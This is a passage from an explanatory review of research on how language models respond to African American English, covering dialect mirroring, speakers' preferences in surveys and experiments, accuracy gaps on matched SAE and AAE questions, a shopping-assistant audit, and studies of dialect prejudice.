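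The AAE was also spread unevenly. Gemini with reasoning used a detectable AAE feature in 37 of the 100 conversations, and typically in only 2 of its 50 attempts at each of those. In a handful of conversations, though, a model used AAE in nearly every attempt. Something in those conversations apparently triggered it, while in most conversations the models wrote SAE.

Differences between the models are harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 mini's turns averaged 24 words and Gemini's 16 or 18, and a longer turn has more places where a dialect feature can occur. In the detection test, the classifier that counted the features also missed about 30 percent of those a linguist had marked, averaged over the five types, though it presumably missed features in the human turns too.

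A linguist who compared pairs of the models' turns preferred GPT-4.1 mini's by a wide margin, but the longer turn won 72 percent of the decided comparisons. The linguist was also the only judge and was not an AAE speaker. For these reasons, the preference is a poor guide to which turns an AAE speaker would find convincing.

### Copying the style without the dialect

Other researchers have found that language models copy their users too much. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, studied WildChat, a large collection of conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share. WildChat covers GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the two models that Fleisig and colleagues tested, so a difference between models can't explain why Blevins found strong convergence and Fleisig's team found almost none.

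Blevins measured convergence separately for each feature, such as whether a message contains a negative word:

convergence = P(reply has the feature, given that the previous message has it) − P(reply has the feature)

A score of zero means that the previous message made no difference. ChatGPT scored 0.213 on negative words in English, so it was about 21 percentage points more likely than usual to use one when the user just had. Users scored 0.081 when replying to ChatGPT. Averaged over nine classes of function words, the small grammatical words such as "the", "not" and "with", ChatGPT scored 0.068 and its users 0.035. People talking to other people scored between 0.020 and 0.036. The gap was wider for common nouns, where ChatGPT scored 0.442 and users scored 0.141. ChatGPT also converged more than its users did in the seven other languages that Blevins examined.

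The noun result probably reflects topic more than style. Blevins chose nouns that have synonyms, so that repeating one would reflect a choice of word. But the English list includes "code", "file", "game", "customer" and "energy". If a user asks why some code doesn't run, a long answer can hardly avoid the word "code", whatever dialect the user or the assistant writes in. Consistent with this, Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau found in *LLMs stick to the point, humans to style* that language models' answers were closer to the question in meaning than human answers were, but further from it in style.

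Function words are a better measure of style, but counting them can't identify a dialect, because every variety of English has them. Suppose the tenant writes, "My heat don't never stay on," which uses two negatives for one negation, as AAE allows. An assistant replies, "If the heat never stays on, tell the landlord in writing." Both messages contain a negative word, so Blevins's measure would correctly count this exchange toward convergence. Fleisig and colleagues would also correctly record that the reply dropped the double negative and the verb without "-s".

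The earlier experiment by Blevins and colleagues, in which models took over one side of existing dialogues, has the same limit. For length and function words, they scored each pair of turns by how similar the amounts were:

match = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

Here a and b are the amounts in the two turns, so a 30-word reply to a 10-word message scores 0.5 for length. A high score does not always mean the model has adapted. Some models without instruction tuning appeared to match people's use of quantifiers, words such as "some" and "many", more closely than humans did. But Blevins and colleagues found that the largest of these models used fewer quantifiers than people whether or not the previous speaker had used one. Most turns contain no quantifier, so a model that rarely uses them will often match by accident.

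Studies disagree on whether models match style more than people do. Using a similarity score of this kind, Durandard and Dhawan (2025) found in *Language Style Matching in Large Language Models* that models scored below the human range or near the bottom of it. Blevins's WildChat study instead measured how far a reply shifts from the model's own average. A model that answers short messages in 200 words and long ones in 300 is adjusting to its users without coming close to how they write. Both findings can be true if ChatGPT adjusts to its users but its default style is far from how most of them write.

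Models can also adapt their grammar. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025) found in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* that conversations between copies of GPT-4o, and between copies of Llama 3, repeated sentence structures more than chance would predict. But both chatbots in such a conversation are most likely writing standard English, so they can pick up each other's sentence patterns without departing from it, as a reply to the tenant in AAE would have to. In 2026, Kou and colleagues measured dialect features directly in five deployed chatbots and found convergence toward AAE of at most 0.009, on a scale where 1 means that the replies to matched AAE and SAE requests differ as much as the requests themselves.

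## What dialect speakers want from a chatbot

In a survey published in 2025, researchers asked 104 Black Americans which variety of English they would want software to write in for each of seven scenarios. Participants could choose a system that always wrote in Standard American English (SAE), always wrote in African American English (AAE), detected the user's variety and adapted to it, or let the user switch between SAE and AAE. They could also say they had no preference as long as the system worked.

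| Scenario | Always SAE | Always AAE | Detect and adapt | User switches | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email autocomplete | 72 | 5 | 3 | 21 | 3 |
| Customer service chatbot | 43 | 12 | 16 | 22 | 11 |
| Educational avatar | 40 | 8 | 12 | 36 | 8 |
| Professional assistant | 35 | 7 | 14 | 39 | 9 |
| Personal assistant | 30 | 13 | 21 | 35 | 5 |
| Household assistant | 27 | 20 | 15 | 32 | 10 |
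| Text-message autocomplete | 22 | 7 | 34 | 34 | 7 |

Email autocomplete was the only scenario in which a majority chose the same answer. For emails, 72 people chose "always SAE", but only 22 did for text messages, even though in both cases the software finishes the user's sentences and the recipient will take the words as the user's. The tenant with the failing heat might well want SAE in an email to the landlord and AAE in a text to a sister about the same heater.

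The other five scenarios are closer to the question of mirroring, because they concern how a system talks to its user. If someone writes in AAE, a system that always uses AAE and a system that adapts to the user will both answer in AAE. Together, those two options got more votes than "always SAE" for a household assistant (35 to 27) and a personal assistant (34 to 30). With only 104 participants, gaps that small don't mean much, but plenty of people would accept AAE at home. The two options got fewer votes than "always SAE" for a professional assistant (21 to 35) and an educational avatar (20 to 40).

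None of the five answers had the system correct the user's wording. Black Americans interviewed about AI writing tools have described such corrections as hurtful and alienating.

### A switch or automatic detection

More participants wanted a switch than wanted automatic detection in every scenario except text messages, where the two tied. Across the five scenarios in which the system talks to the user, the switch got 164 votes and detection got 78.

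Users who turn on dialect responses themselves have at least asked for them. A system that tries to detect dialect automatically can guess wrong. The small chat models that De Timmerman and colleagues tested often reported that verb endings were missing when they were present. Even when the system guesses correctly, the user may not want a reply in dialect. *Black LLMirror*, a workshop proposal, describes the risk that a model will mistake a minority user's dialect for a personal writing style and imitate it.

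Text messages may be different because the software only has to match how the user has already written to a particular friend. That is easier than deciding how a machine should address a stranger.

The survey supports offering a switch more strongly than it supports any particular default. The respondents who chose the switch did not say how it should be set at first, and that setting matters because some users will never find the switch.

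Participants were also judging imagined products, so those who voted for detection or "always AAE" were probably picturing detection that works or good AAE. The researchers recruited Black Americans, not all of whom speak AAE, so some participants may have been choosing for a variety they don't use. At least 81 participants had attended some college.

### How convincing the models' AAE is

The same researchers tested whether models could write AAE that Black Americans would accept. They took openings from interviews with AAE speakers and from AAE posts on Twitter, and had GPT, Llama and Mixtral models continue them. They told each model to write in AAE and gave it two to five real examples. A separate group of 228 Black Americans then rated the models' continuations and the real ones, without knowing which were which, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

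For the interviews, annotators rated the models' text as sounding more like something a Black American would say (0.85 to 1.01) than the real speakers' text (0.39). They disagreed that the text seemed to mock AAE, both for the real speakers (−0.88) and for the models (−0.46 to −0.74), and the difference was not statistically significant. On average, they also disagreed that they would be offended if a chatbot said it.

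The Twitter results were less favorable to Llama. Annotators leaned slightly toward finding its posts mocking (0.14, compared with −0.79 for the real posts) and were close to neutral on whether Llama's posts would offend them coming from a chatbot.

Imitation did better here than it had with Fleisig's raters or in the tests by Aich and colleagues, which covered more charged subjects.

But GPT outscored real speakers while using more AAE features than they did. When annotators judged whether the interview text contained AAE features, GPT scored 1.18 and the speakers scored 0.18. The annotators even disagreed, with a score of −0.57, that the real AAE tweets contained AAE features. They may have been comparing the text with an idea of AAE that has more of these features than the AAE people actually write, in which case a model could score well by exaggerating.

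### Accepting or refusing a suggestion

*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) measured how much people rely on an assistant that uses their variety. The study recruited 498 Black Americans who said they often used AAE, and 487 LGBTQ+ people who said they often used Queer slang, the vocabulary of drag and other queer communities. Each participant watched two clips of under a minute and answered hard questions about details, such as the color of a woman's watch. An agent offered suggestions in SAE for one clip, and another agent used the participant's own variety for the other. Participants could accept each suggestion or work out the answer themselves, and reliance was the share of suggestions they accepted.

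Basoah and colleagues report effect sizes as *d*, the difference measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. For each statistically significant difference, the table gives the size and the agent it favored.

| Measure | AAE speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | SAE, 0.12 | no significant difference, 0.08 |
| Trust | SAE, 0.19 | no significant difference, 0.03 |
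| Satisfaction | SAE, 0.20 | no significant difference, 0.07 |
| Lower frustration | SAE, 0.21 | SAE, 0.245 |
| Social presence | no significant difference, 0.05 | Queer slang, 0.23 |
| Overall preference | SAE, 0.44 | no significant difference, 0.009 |

Participants rated social presence, the feeling of connection with the agent, through statements about warmth and sociability. AAE speakers felt no more social presence with the AAE agent, so the dialect somewhat reduced trust in the agent without making it seem warmer.

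AAE speakers' overall preference for SAE was much larger than its effect on their behavior. The difference in reliance was only 0.12, so many participants must have relied on the two agents about equally, even if they disliked how one of them talked.

The AAE in this experiment also contained little of the dialect's grammar. Basoah and colleagues showed only the opening phrase of each suggestion and left out the answer, so that participants wouldn't judge the suggestions on their plausibility. The SAE agent offered "Of course, I think it's", and the AAE agent offered "Fa sho, I feel like it's". Other AAE phrases included "A'ight, I'd say it's" and "I'm wit it, think it's". Most of the difference is slang and respelling. "I'm glad you askin me this" does drop a form of "be", but a phrase this short has little room for AAE grammar.

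GPT-4 produced the phrases from SAE originals, and Basoah and colleagues kept those that at least four out of five online raters associated most strongly with AAE. The raters came from all backgrounds and were choosing which dialect a phrase resembled, so a parody of AAE could also have passed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AAE speakers don't want a quiz assistant to say "Fa sho", but weaker evidence about whether they want an assistant that uses habitual "be" correctly in a full reply.

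The comparisons in the table also leave out some participants. Basoah and colleagues included only those who said one agent "definitely" used the variety and the other did not use it at all, which left 399 in the AAE group and 406 in the Queer slang group. This excluded anyone who thought the AAE agent only sometimes sounded like AAE, and those people may have minded the agent less.

### Why the two groups differed

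Participants' comments differed even more than their ratings. Basoah and colleagues coded 156 comments about the Queer slang agent as expressing positive emotions, compared with 21 about the AAE agent. One participant wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!"

Basoah and colleagues point out that many people learn AAE at home as their first variety, while most people pick up Queer slang later in life. They also suggest that AAE speakers may see a machine's imitation as an intrusion, because a machine cannot belong to their group. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them, and its design did not allow a direct comparison of the two groups.

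The agents also played different kinds of characters. For the Queer slang agent, the researchers told GPT-4 to imitate celebrities such as the drag performer RuPaul. Audiences expect drag to be exaggerated, so overdoing the slang is less of a failure for this agent than for the AAE agent. Even so, some participants thought the Queer slang agent overdid the slang or mocked LGBTQ+ people.

AAE speakers who disliked the AAE agent had opposing reasons. One said that it sounded like someone who didn't "know how to speak proper English". Another disliked the idea of an AI using AAE, especially if the programmer wasn't Black. The first participant was judging AAE by the standards of SAE, while the second was protecting it from outsiders. Both count as preferring SAE, but a developer would need to do quite different things to win them over.

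### The same dialect in print and aloud

*Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) reports results that varied with both the amount of AAE and the medium. The researchers took 100 written dialogues between a user and someone in a role such as a receptionist, teacher or doctor. Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each rewrote the second speaker's turns with low, medium or high amounts of AAE, creating nine text chatbots to compare with an SAE version. Twelve university students who had grown up around AAE and used it often rated the dialogues.

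The SAE version got the best ratings on every quality, with the largest advantages in trustworthiness and suitability for the role. The high versions did worst, but the low and medium versions were still mostly acceptable. They generally scored above the middle of the five-point scale for understanding, warmth and trustworthiness, and were about as inoffensive as the SAE version.

The extra AAE in the high versions was mostly respelling to show pronunciation, such as "runnin'" for "running". These versions averaged more than three such respellings per turn, and Finch and colleagues think the respellings made the dialect look exaggerated. The prompt specified a middle-aged Black woman, but evaluators said that most of the models sounded more like a young man.

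The rewriting may also have made the chatbot less polite. In one dialogue, a woman is trying to reach her husband at a motel. The original receptionist begins, "I'm sorry, ma'am", and says there is no record of the reservation. The AAE receptionist begins, "Look here, I done checked and ain't seein' no reservation like that." The rewrite dropped the apology, although Finch and colleagues had told the models to keep the content the same. An AAE speaker who worked at a front desk would know how to apologize, so a rater could easily find this receptionist unsuitable without objecting to AAE.

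For the spoken chatbots, Finch and colleagues fed Claude's versions into a speech generator that copied the voice of a Black woman from a collection of interviews with AAE speakers. Eight students compared these with SAE wording in a standard American voice. The copied voice scored higher than that baseline for warmth, similarity to the listener and willingness to talk to the chatbot when it used a little AAE, but generally scored lower when it used a lot.

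The best spoken chatbot combined the Black voice with SAE wording, so the results do not simply show that AAE works aloud but not in print. This chatbot outscored the baseline on suitability for the role, ease of communication and several other qualities, although the Black voice was somewhat less clear. The improvement seems to have come mainly from the voice. Listeners may have been more tolerant of light AAE wording because it matched the voice they heard.

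Respelling also draws more attention to pronunciation than speech does. Many English speakers say "runnin'" in casual conversation, and nobody notices. On the page, the spelling makes the pronunciation stand out, and readers may wonder why the writer wanted them to notice it. A voice can sound Black without respelled words. A text chatbot has no accent to convey, so it could use AAE grammar with ordinary spelling, as in "The heat be going out". Finch and colleagues did not test this option separately.

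The gains were modest, and the results come from a few students at one university. Each kind of voice also came from a single recording, so listeners who preferred the Black voice may simply have liked that particular woman's voice.

### An assistant's words and a user's words

Speakers of other varieties also distinguish between what a person may say and what an assistant should write. In *DialectLLM*, Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) asked linguists and native speakers to mark how common each listed grammatical feature was in their own variety and whether a model should use it in a reply. They rejected up to 90 percent of the features for models, depending on the variety. All of them considered the filler "like" common, but none wanted a model to use it.

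Oh and colleagues then produced two versions of the same replies. The user version included the grammar that people in the country use. The assistant version kept only the grammar that the annotators had approved for a model. Both versions had local words and spellings. Australian replies in both mention "car parks" and "travellers", but only the user version addresses people as "youse". Native speakers of six varieties compared 100 pairs for each variety and chose the reply that better represented how a model should respond.

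| Variety | Preferred assistant version | No clear preference | Preferred user version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Nigerian | 91% | 1% | 8% |
| Philippine | 88% | 7% | 5% |
| Australian | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Scottish | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| Indian | 53% | 41% | 6% |

On average, the assistant version won about 81 percent of the comparisons and the user version about 4 percent. The results were closest for Indian English, though the user version rarely won there either. An Irish annotator called the user version "too colloquial". A Nigerian annotator liked an assistant version for its "neighbourly" tone and its spelling of "organise".

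The instructions may have encouraged this result. Oh and colleagues reused the procedure from an earlier comparison, in which they had told annotators that users might use nonstandard constructions but "the model generally should not". An annotator who read that would have good reason to choose the more standard reply.

Some of the versions in the user's dialect were also strange. A language model had applied the grammar rules one at a time, and one Australian reply recommended roadside restaurants as "your most best bet". An Australian could reject that as a poor imitation of Australian English even if a person had written it.

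The study did not compare either version with a reply in plain SAE, so it does not show that speakers want even the milder one. It does suggest that adapting is less risky when the chatbot uses local vocabulary and spelling but leaves most of the informal grammar to the user. That is easier for Australian English, which has its own standard spelling, than for AAE, which shares its spelling with SAE. The six varieties did not include AAE, and Nigerian English is not the same as Nigerian Pidgin.

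### Why convincing AAE can still be unwelcome

Black annotators found the models' AAE convincing and mostly inoffensive, yet AAE speakers preferred SAE when an assistant spoke to them. These findings are compatible because the two groups were judging different things. The annotators were reading the words of an interviewee or someone posting online, and were mainly deciding whether a Black American would say them. A person can think so and still not want a company's software to talk that way. The annotators did say whether the same words would offend them coming from a chatbot, but someone who isn't offended may still not like it.

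The amount of AAE also matters. GPT's interview continuations seemed to contain more AAE than real speech, which helped when annotators were looking for AAE. But in Finch's dialogues, more AAE made the chatbots less welcome. If developers tune a model to sound as recognizably AAE as possible, fewer AAE speakers may want to read what it writes.

The same person may want different things from a chatbot in different settings. In the video quiz, people wanted a fact, and a friendly opening phrase didn't provide one. *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with tone in a map-reading task, where people were more satisfied with a friendly chatbot than with a curt one but did best with plain written directions and no chatbot. In the survey, more people wanted AAE from a household assistant, a more relaxed setting, than in any of the work scenarios.

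A larger gap in this evidence is that nobody in these studies wrote to a system in their own dialect and got a reply in it. Basoah's participants clicked buttons beside questions in SAE, and Finch's students read or heard conversations in which the user spoke SAE. The woman looking for her husband had not used any AAE when the receptionist answered her in it, so the receptionist's reply is closer to that of the Japanese speaker who answers a learner in English than to mirroring. People may react better when the assistant follows their lead, or worse if they feel it is copying them, but we can't tell which from either experiment.

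### Habit and the people averages leave out

People may prefer SAE partly because software has always used it. One of Basoah's participants thought the SAE agent sounded "normal and like an actual AI". Finch and colleagues suggest that preferences could change as people get used to other kinds of chatbot. If so, a developer who uses these findings to justify an SAE-only assistant is relying on expectations that earlier software helped create.

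The preference for SAE is real even if some of it is habit. The participant who objected to non-Black programmers had a reason that practice with an AAE chatbot wouldn't change, and it would be patronizing to tell AAE speakers that they only think they want SAE. To find out how much is habit, researchers could give people an assistant with a dialect switch for several months, rather than the roughly 15 minutes of the video experiment, and see which setting they settle on.

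The samples also lean toward people comfortable with standard English on a screen. Basoah and colleagues recruited through Prolific, Finch's evaluators were students, and Oh and colleagues looked for annotators with relevant experience. Someone who rarely types in SAE and mostly uses voice input on a phone might answer differently.

Averages also obscure differences in what people want. Twenty of the 104 people in the survey wanted a household assistant to use AAE all the time, though more chose "always SAE". In the video experiment, the most common theme in comments about the AAE agent was that it resonated with the participant, which Basoah and colleagues coded in 44 comments. An assistant that never wrote AAE would suit the average participant in that experiment, but it would disappoint the one who said the AAE agent's answers "felt more like me talking".

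## The same question asked in two dialects

Even users who are happy with replies in Standard American English (SAE) lose out if those replies are worse than the ones SAE writers get. Researchers test for this by asking a model the same question in two dialects and comparing the answers. In most of these tests, models make more mistakes when the question is in African American English (AAE).

### Reasoning problems in AAE

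*Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReDial, a set of 1,216 reasoning problems, each written in both SAE and AAE. The team took the SAE problems from seven existing tests of coding, math, logic and planning, and hired 13 people who considered themselves proficient in AAE to rewrite them. The writers could rephrase freely and add filler words, but could not change numbers, units, names or code. A second AAE speaker checked that each rewrite sounded natural, and people who did not speak AAE checked that it kept the essential information.

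In one pair, John is raising money for a school trip that costs $300. The school will pay half, and John has $50. The AAE version of the question is "How much money John be missin' if he got $50". The answer is $100 in either dialect, so nobody has to judge a reply's tone or style to mark it.

Lin and colleagues tested models in late 2024. Given each problem with no extra instructions, the models averaged 59.7 percent accuracy in SAE and 52.9 percent in AAE. OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 83.2 to 71.6 percent, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86.5 to 81.0, and OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, from 89.2 to 86.6. Only the small Llama 3 8B had a drop that could easily have been due to chance.

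About four-fifths of GPT-4o's loss came from the planning problems. Each problem lists the steps of a task, how long each step takes and which steps must come before others, and the model has to find the shortest possible total time. GPT-4o solved 78.3 percent of them in SAE and 31.2 percent in AAE. When the team told it to think step by step, it solved 76.2 percent in SAE and 66.2 percent in AAE. The instruction more than doubled the AAE score but barely changed the SAE score, so GPT-4o was probably already working through the SAE problems step by step and often not doing so in AAE.

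Lin and colleagues also had models restate each problem in SAE before solving it. This generally helped, but even with this step, the models did worse on the AAE problems than they had on the SAE originals without it. They also wrote longer answers, which cost more to produce.

### Why the human rewrites were harder

To see how much of the gap came from grammar, Lin and colleagues made a second set of AAE problems with Multi-VALUE, a program that applies a dialect's documented grammar rules to SAE text. The models generally made more mistakes as the program added more AAE features. But for four of the five models in this test, even the versions with the most features lowered performance less than the human rewrites did.

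The human writers changed wording as well as grammar. For example, they replaced the SAE instruction to "encode" an answer with one to "wrap" it up. Words such as "up", "gon" and "gotta" were among the best clues to which dialect a problem was written in, and GPT-4o tended to lose more accuracy on problems with more of them. Lin and colleagues conclude that real AAE contains idioms and conversational habits that grammar rules leave out.

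That is probably right, but some rewrites also differ from their originals in ways that have little to do with dialect. They contain typos such as "tehn", and one coding problem has "Aight, Listen" and "feel me?" added to it. One math problem says that a man sold four fewer boxes of apple pie on Saturday than on Sunday, and then that on Sunday he sold "15 more boxes of apple pie". Lin and colleagues present GPT-4o's confusion about this problem as a failure to reason in AAE. But if "15 more" means 15 more than on Saturday, as GPT-4o interpreted it, the two statements contradict each other in any dialect.

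The habitual "be" in John's problem is also odd, since John is short of money only once. AAE speakers may use the form more freely than the grammars suggest, or a writer whose job was to produce AAE may have overused it. ReDial may therefore overstate the dialect gap, while the program, which leaves out idiom, probably understates it.

### How large the gap is in newer models

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) repeated the test with newer models after correcting errors in ReDial and removing duplicates, which left 1,200 pairs. Each model answered once with instructions to reason first and once without. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four kinds of problem.

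| Model | SAE, with reasoning | AAE, with reasoning | Gap in points | Gap without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Mini | 90.1 | 86.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 92.3 | 87.9 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| Qwen 8B | 81.1 | 79.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Llama 70B | 73.7 | 69.3 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Llama 8B | 55.9 | 50.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 27B | 66.7 | 65.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 12B | 63.9 | 59.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 |

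All eight models did 1.5 to 5.7 points worse in AAE. These gaps are smaller than GPT-4o's 11.6 points, but the two sets of results are not directly comparable because Yang changed the wording and format of many problems.

A three-point gap matters more for a model that is rarely wrong. With reasoning, GPT-5.5 got 8.9 percent of the problems wrong in SAE and 12.0 percent wrong in AAE, so AAE users would see about a third more mistakes. Reasoning made GPT-5.5 far more accurate in both dialects but barely narrowed the gap. For four of the other models, it widened the gap.

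Bigger models did not reliably have smaller gaps either. Gemma 27B had a smaller gap than Gemma 12B, but Qwen 27B had a larger one than Qwen 8B. GPT-5.5, the strongest OpenAI model in the test, is no longer the company's newest.

The gap disappeared or reversed for some combinations of model and task. With reasoning, Llama 70B solved 81.2 percent of the coding problems in both dialects, and Qwen 8B did better on planning problems in AAE (74.7 percent) than in SAE (68.9 percent). Yang used only 225 planning problems, so the Qwen result could be partly luck.

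Gaps are also small on some easier questions. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used Multi-VALUE to rewrite three large sets of questions in six varieties of English. On AAE versions of school-level science questions, GPT-4o mini's score fell 0.7 points from 97.7 percent. It fell 1.9 points on yes-or-no questions that people had typed into Google and 2.3 on exam questions from 57 subjects. For Chicano English, a variety that many Mexican Americans speak, GPT-4o mini lost only 0.1 points on the science questions and 0.5 on the Google questions, where the small model Gemma 2B gained 0.7. But Multi-VALUE has few rules for Chicano English, so many of those questions hardly changed.

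The abstract of the same study gives a much larger figure, a reduction of up to 20 percent. That figure covers only the questions a model had answered correctly in SAE, so accuracy could only fall. On the exam questions, Gemma 2B scored 34.1 percent in SAE and 34.2 percent in AAE, yet it lost 15.6 points when only the questions it got right in SAE were counted. This shows that a change of dialect often changes the answer. But because the method leaves out every question a model got right only in AAE, it is a poor measure of how much worse AAE users fare overall.

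### Looking for the cause

One possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the pieces, or tokens, that a model reads. Tokenizers tend to keep common words whole and split unusual ones, so "building" might be one token and "buildin'" three. Yang compared seven tokenizers on tweets in African American English and their Standard American English rewrites, and found that the original tweets took an average of 0.07 more tokens per word.

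To test whether the way tokenizers split dialect words causes mistakes, Yang fed ReDial to nine small models one character at a time. If the splitting were the problem, the dialect gap should have shrunk. Instead it narrowed in four models and widened in five, with no significant change overall. This largely rules out the splitting of the user's question as the cause. But tokenization could still have had an effect during training, because the models learned English through their ordinary tokenizers, and switching to characters afterward could not undo that.

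Token counts also don't predict which dialects reduce accuracy. Yang found that Multi-VALUE's Singaporean English takes fewer tokens than SAE, presumably because it drops words. Yet all three models in Pan and colleagues' study lost more accuracy on Singaporean English than on any other variety, for both the Google and the science questions.

Another possible cause is that AAE is less familiar to models. Researchers measure unfamiliarity with perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting the next token of a text. Llama 3.1 70B had an average perplexity of 9.4 on the SAE half of ReDial and 17.5 on the AAE half. To test this explanation, Lin and colleagues added typing errors to the SAE problems until they were even harder to predict than the AAE ones. The two larger models in this test still did better on the misspelled SAE than on the AAE. Yang similarly found that AAE lowered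 accuracy by about 3.1 points, while random misspellings or translation into another language lowered it by between 0.04 and 1.2. Models can evidently handle plenty of text that is hard to predict, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the gap.

Pan and colleagues traced much of the performance loss from dialect to three constructions: "it" in place of "there" (as in "It's a leak in the kitchen"), a missing form of "be" before a noun phrase, and "y'all". On the questions where each one could occur, it accounted for at least 45 percent of the total loss, and for 64 to 85 percent in the American varieties. Several dialects share these constructions, so training models on a handful of them might help many users.

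Yang also looked at how models learn, using gradients. When a model trains on a text, the gradient specifies how much to change each of its internal numbers, and in which direction, to predict that text better. Two texts that would change the model in similar ways have a gradient similarity close to 1. Yang compared the two dialects with this score:

z = (average similarity of matched AAE and SAE problems − average similarity of unrelated SAE problems) / standard deviation for the unrelated SAE problems

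A model that learned mainly from meaning should score well above zero, but the nine models averaged −2.64. Two unrelated problems in SAE had more similar effects on a model (a similarity of about 0.57) than the same problem in two dialects (about 0.35).

Yang concludes that AAE is harder for models to learn from, but the scores may reflect spelling and phrasing more than meaning. A gradient of this kind depends on every word the model has to predict, so predicting "finna" produces a different gradient from predicting "going to", even in a model that treats them as synonyms. Writing the SAE problems in alternating capitals, which doesn't change their meaning, lowered the similarity even further, to 0.29. The average similarity was also nearly the same when a model solved a problem in both dialects (0.348) as when it got at least one version wrong (0.354), so the gradients do not explain which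 questions models get wrong.

The cause is therefore probably somewhere in training, but no one has shown where. Yang trained no models but argues that the disadvantage builds up at every stage, including in reward models. The reward models' preferences between the dialects varied with the task.

### A shopping assistant that missed the question

In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with questions that Amazon had suggested or reported from customers. They used Multi-VALUE to put the questions into African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. They also made versions without capitals, without punctuation and with typing errors, and typed all 720 prompts into the app by hand.

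When asked "is this jacket machine washable?" on a jacket's product page, Rufus named the fabric and gave the washing instructions. When asked "this here jacket machine washable?", it offered links to other jackets.

Harvey and colleagues counted a response from Rufus as unsure if it asked for more details or said it had no access to the information, and as incorrect if it was wrong or irrelevant. Prompts in AAE, Indian English and Singaporean English got incorrect responses significantly more often than prompts in SAE, and those in Indian and Singaporean English also got unsure responses significantly more often. Typing errors made the responses worse, especially for Singaporean English. In one prompt with a typo, Rufus took "OLED TVs" for "Olde TVs" and praised their vintage look.

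Many of the errors came from the missing "is". Rufus got questions about a specific product wrong in 6 of 108 cases (6 percent) when they included the verb, but it searched for other products in 25 of 36 cases (69 percent) when they left it out. The prompts were probably versions of only about six original questions, so the exact percentages could easily change with a different set, though the difference is far too large to dismiss.

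Rufus probably failed because "this jacket machine washable" looks like the keywords people type into a search box. It may have run a search without making any judgment about the user. A person standing next to the jacket would have understood the question, and so would a model that accounted for AAE speakers being able to drop "is". Replying in AAE would not have fixed the failure, because a friendly list of other jackets still wouldn't tell the customer how to wash this one. Rufus was in beta during the audit, and Amazon may have changed it since.

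### Easier explanations

A model can also answer a question correctly in both dialects but explain the answer differently depending on the dialect of the question. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compares the SAE explanations that seven models gave for questions asked in SAE and AAE. A language model converted the questions into AAE using 11 features of AAE grammar, and AAE speakers rated a sample of the results about 8 out of 10 for realism.

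The models were less accurate in AAE here too. GPT-4 fell from 85.3 to 71.1 percent in social science and from 80.4 to 68.7 percent in the humanities, but only from 63.8 to 62.0 percent on logic puzzles. The social science and humanities drops are much larger than those Pan and colleagues found for GPT-4o mini on questions from the same exam collection, but the two studies used different models and different ways of producing AAE. When Zhou and colleagues had AAE questions converted back into SAE, 93.7 percent kept their meaning, so changes of meaning may account for some of the lost accuracy.

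For the explanations, the team used the Flesch Reading Ease score:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

In all seven models, explanations for AAE questions scored 4.6 to 11.2 points higher than those for SAE questions, meaning they were easier to read. GPT-4's score rose from 40.5 for SAE to 48.5 for AAE, which is still college level, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 46.9 to 58.0, which is high-school level. The explanations for AAE questions were not significantly shorter. They also contained more pronouns, more positive words such as "good" and "nice", and more social words such as "friend", while those for SAE questions sounded more certain.

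If the models gave AAE speakers thinner explanations because of a lower estimate of the speakers' ability, this would resemble the competence downshift that Dupree and Fiske found among white liberals. Zhou and colleagues lean toward this view and describe the difference as a likely sign of harmful bias.

But the Flesch formula counts only words, sentences and syllables. Using one fewer syllable in every eleven words would raise a score by about eight points, even if the argument stayed the same. Explanations often repeat the wording of a question, so these may have been plainer only because the questions were. To show that the content was simpler, researchers would have to check whether the AAE explanations left out steps, reasons or qualifications. For now, the study shows that the explanations were easier to read, and many people who write in SAE might prefer them.

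Less consistent answers are harder to defend. Zhou and colleagues asked each model the same 100 questions ten times. GPT-4 was right 88 percent of the time in SAE and 76 percent in AAE. Its answers also varied more in AAE, so someone who asked a question twice to be sure would more often get two different answers.

A longer prompt narrowed GPT-4's overall accuracy gap without any retraining, from 10.7 points with ordinary instructions to 4.8. The prompt combined several requests, such as to answer like an expert teacher and to recognize the dialect. Accuracy rose from 71.8 to 78.8 percent in AAE and slightly in SAE.

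### What a model infers about the writer

A model that replies in polite SAE may still be prejudiced against the user. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* by adapting the matched-guise technique, in which people rate speakers they hear in different dialects. They showed models tweets in AAE and SAE, without naming the dialect or the writer's race, and asked about the writer. Models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 associated the AAE tweets with more negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and more criminality. In one scenario, a model had to choose between life in prison and the death penalty for the writer of a tweet. Making models larger and training them on human feedback did not remove the prejudice.

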